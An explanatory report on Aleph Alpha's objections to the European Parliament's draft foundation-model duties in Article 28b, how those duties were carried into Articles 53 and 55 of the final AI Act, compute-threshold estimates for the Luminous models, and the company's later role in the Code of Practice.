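Andrulis set out his objections to Parliament's draft in his written answers for the Bundestag hearing of 24 May 2023. The CDU/CSU, then in opposition, had proposed him as an expert, according to the Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen* (2023). He wrote the answers before the 12 meetings with ministers. They quote specific passages of Article 28b, so they can be compared with the final law.

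### The four duties he objected to

Two of Parliament's committees had approved the draft on 11 May. Andrulis objected to four of its duties for makers of foundation models:

- They had to show that they had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The draft mentioned independent experts as one way to do this.
- They had to write extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions for the companies building on their models.
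- If a model generated text, images or other content, they had to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the copyrighted data used to train it.
- They had to design and test a model for appropriate performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how easily people can correct it), safety and cybersecurity.

Andrulis's main objection was the cost. To assess risks to health, the environment and the rule of law, a company needs experts in all these fields, and a small one would have to hire them or buy their advice. He thought nobody could predict what this would cost. Large non-European companies could meet such demands with "armies of lawyers", and he was not surprised that they were calling for strict regulation. He put Aleph Alpha's funding at about a thousandth of OpenAI's. He said the draft was already causing extra work because customers were raising its future requirements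 in contract negotiations.

At the hearing he also argued that a model's maker can neither foresee nor control how customers use it. The Bundestag's verbatim record, *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023), records him comparing the draft to a law that makes computer manufacturers responsible for the nasty letters people write on their machines. He wanted separate laws to cover copyright and data protection, and he wanted as little regulation as possible overall.

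Catelijne Muller of ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, disagreed about how foreseeable the risks were. She said that OpenAI had itself described GPT-4's risks quite well, and that it was not hard to draw conclusions from them. For example, a model that tends to make things up is a poor choice for medical diagnosis.

The argument about cost was more plausible, but it was made without figures. When a member of the liberal FDP asked Andrulis what compliance would cost Aleph Alpha, Rasmus Rothe, the chair of KI Bundesverband, answered instead. He said nobody knew exactly, because the drafts kept changing. Hacker, who also spoke at the hearing, agreed that some compliance costs are fixed and that the rules could leave the market to Google and Microsoft. By December, however, he thought Aleph Alpha could afford rules like Parliament's.

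Andrulis accepted some duties. He wrote that companies using AI for high-risk purposes need to know how the supplier's methods work and be able to run important functions on their own computers. Such duties would have suited Aleph Alpha, which advertised independence from American cloud services.

His objections had no visible effect on Parliament. The text it adopted on 14 June, later published in the EU's Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024), still contains all four duties in the wording he had quoted. Any softening came in the later trilogues.

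### Which duties survived

The final Act splits the four duties between Article 53, which applies to all general-purpose AI models, and Article 55, which adds duties for the most powerful ones, called systemic-risk models.

| Duty in draft Article 28b | Final Act: all general-purpose models | Final Act: systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce foreseeable risks | No | Yes, for systemic risks |
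| Technical documentation and instructions | Yes, with an exception for open-source models | Yes, including open-source models |
| Public summary of copyrighted training data | Yes, and it now covers all training content | Yes, the same |
| Design and test for performance, interpretability, safety and security | No | Partly: evaluation, testing and cybersecurity |

So Andrulis got what he wanted on two of the four duties, as long as Aleph Alpha's models were not classed as posing systemic risk. According to Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, a copy of the official text, makers of such models must evaluate them, have testers try to make them misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against attackers. Neither article requires a model to be predictable, interpretable or corrigible.

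He failed to keep copyright out of the AI Act, and *Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the law, shows that the rules became broader. The public summary must describe all the content used for training, not just copyrighted works. Makers also need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders' decisions to opt their works out of data mining. Article 28b did not require such a policy.

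Article 53 requires model makers to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to explain their models' abilities and limits to companies that build on them. The second duty resembles the transparency Andrulis had asked for. But the article gives customers no right to run a model on their own computers, and he had complained at the hearing that the draft left out this kind of independence.

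He had also warned that Article 28b would make it risky to use any open-source model. The final Act exempts open-source models from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's parameters and let others use, change and redistribute it. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory for these models.

Article 62 requires member states to offer small companies training and advice, and the AI Office to provide standard templates. Small developers of general-purpose models still have to comply with Article 53.

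### Were the rules watered down?

The four duties were only part of Article 28b, which had ten in its two main lists. Of the other six, the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI moved to a separate article on AI systems. The remaining five do not apply to ordinary model makers in the final Act:

- using only training data checked for suitability and bias
- reducing energy use
- running a quality management system
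- registering the model in an EU database
- building in safeguards against illegal content

The final law still requires providers to document a model's training data and energy use, but this is a much lighter duty than improving them.

An ordinary developer escaped seven of the ten duties, including the two that survive only for systemic-risk models. This supports the watchdogs' claim of "a watering down of the rules", but not LobbyControl's stronger claim that Aleph Alpha and Mistral freed themselves from regulation, because Article 53 binds both companies. The count also gives every duty equal weight, although registering a model takes far less work than assessing its risks to democracy.

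The final Act is weaker on foundation models than Article 28b, which was Parliament's negotiating position and never became law, but stricter than the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no specific rules for them.

Some experts who did not represent an AI company also wanted lighter duties for some models. Natali Helberger of the University of Amsterdam, whom the Greens had proposed for the hearing, saw good reasons to treat very large and smaller providers differently, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for online platforms. She did not want to exempt the smaller ones altogether. The AI Act's two levels of duties follow a similar logic, but they depend on computing power rather than the number of users.

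Hacker came closer to Andrulis's position, telling the committee that risk management should focus mainly on applications, but he also wanted minimum standards on training data and harmful content for all models. The final Act exempts makers of ordinary models from the general duty to manage risks and from most of those minimum standards.

This does not solve the problem Wachter had raised, that a model's flaws pass into every product built on it. Smaller models can also be biased. Under Article 53, their makers must document how they looked for bias in the data but have no duty to remove it. Companies that use these models for a high-risk purpose, such as choosing job applicants, then have to deal with the bias themselves.

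### Aleph Alpha's models and the compute threshold

How much Aleph Alpha gained depends on whether its models would have counted as systemic-risk models. The main test in the European Commission's *Article 51* is whether training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

A common formula gives a rough estimate of a model's training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training data. The 6 is the number of operations needed per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

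Meta trained Llama 2, a 2023 model with 70 billion parameters like the largest Luminous, on two trillion tokens. If Aleph Alpha had used as much data, the estimate would be:

6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10^23 operations

This is about 8 percent of the threshold. The assumption is probably generous, since Aleph Alpha had far less money than Meta.

The formula can also be used to calculate how much training data would have taken each model over a threshold. The table includes Pharia-1-LLM-7B, a smaller model that Aleph Alpha released in 2024. The table's first threshold is 10^23 operations, above which the European Commission treats a model that can generate language as a general-purpose AI model.

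| Model | Parameters | Tokens needed for 10^23 (general-purpose) | Tokens needed for 10^25 (systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharia-1-LLM-7B | 7 billion | 2.4 trillion | 238 trillion |
| Smallest Luminous | 13 billion | 1.3 trillion | 128 trillion |
| Middle Luminous | 30 billion | 0.6 trillion | 56 trillion |
| Largest Luminous | 70 billion | 0.2 trillion | 24 trillion |

Even the largest Luminous model would have needed training on about 12 times as much data as Llama 2 to count as a systemic-risk model. The smaller ones may not have reached even the lower threshold, in which case Article 53 would probably not have applied to them either.

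The exact level of the higher threshold therefore mattered little to Aleph Alpha at the time. At 8.4 × 10^23 operations, the largest Luminous model would have been just below even the 10^24 threshold that Hacker preferred. The decision to have two levels at all helped the company, because under Article 28b its models would have faced the same duties as GPT-4.

The Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk group even below the computing-power threshold of 10^25 if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most powerful models. This was unlikely to affect Luminous. The Commission can also change the threshold, which it says it is reviewing.

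### The company's verdict on the deal

Aleph Alpha gave the deal a moderate welcome on 12 December 2023, before the full text was available. The company said it had "always advocated a moderate regulatory approach", a milder position than Andrulis's request in May for as little regulation as possible. The welcome fits the mixed result in the table. Aleph Alpha did not claim credit for the late changes to the rules, writing only that they "appear to have recently found their way" in.

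As in May, the company feared that the law's undefined terms would hurt smaller providers. It also warned that rules stricter than those elsewhere would put Europe at a disadvantage. But it thought a central AI Office could be useful and promised to implement the law "in an exemplary manner". Andrulis's comments in late January were similarly mixed.

### Helping to write the Code of Practice

The law left many details of the new duties open. The Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, was meant to fill them in. Under Article 53, companies that don't sign the Code have to convince the Commission that they comply in some other way, at least until there are official technical standards.

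Aleph Alpha signed the Code in 2025. In *A Signature and a Stance*, the company wrote that the AI Office had invited it to contribute to the drafting. It claimed to have helped get strong standards on transparency, copyright and "security-by-design" into the final version, while keeping them feasible for small companies.

This is a marked change from 2023, when Andrulis wanted copyright kept out of AI regulation and objected to the duties on documentation and training data. By 2025 these duties were law, so Aleph Alpha had good reason to want clear instructions for complying with them. The post praises the Code for creating legal certainty, which Andrulis thought the draft Act lacked. Aleph Alpha also sold to public authorities and large companies by then, so a reputation for following the rules was good for business.

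The post does not name the chapters that the company signed. Whether it signed the safety and security chapter makes little practical difference, because the Commission describes that chapter as relevant only to makers of systemic-risk models. None of the models in the table above came close to that category.

The AI Office's invitation is evidence of direct contact with the Commission about the rules for general-purpose models. This contact came after the Act was finished, so it cannot explain the changes of late 2023. The company's claim to have shaped the Code is hard to assess because the post does not identify any passage the company proposed or changed.

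Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl criticised the drafting in 2025, saying that model developers had been given separate workshops with the experts leading the work, while civil society groups had fewer chances to influence the text. Aleph Alpha's invitation broadly fits this criticism, but the company did not say whether it attended these workshops.

### The revision of 2026

In 2026 the EU revised the AI Act to make it easier to apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites a compliance burden "heavier than expected" as one reason, and attributes it to delays in preparing technical standards for high-risk systems and in setting up national authorities. The revision also extends some of the help for small companies to somewhat larger ones, so that a growing firm does not lose all of it at once.

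Andrulis had made similar complaints about cost and uncertainty since 2023, but so had much of European industry. The revision also did not ease the duties he had singled out. The Commission's edition of the Act from 27 July 2026 marks the passages that the revision changed, and none are in Articles 51 or 53. The documentation duties, copyright policy, training summary and 10^25 threshold remained.
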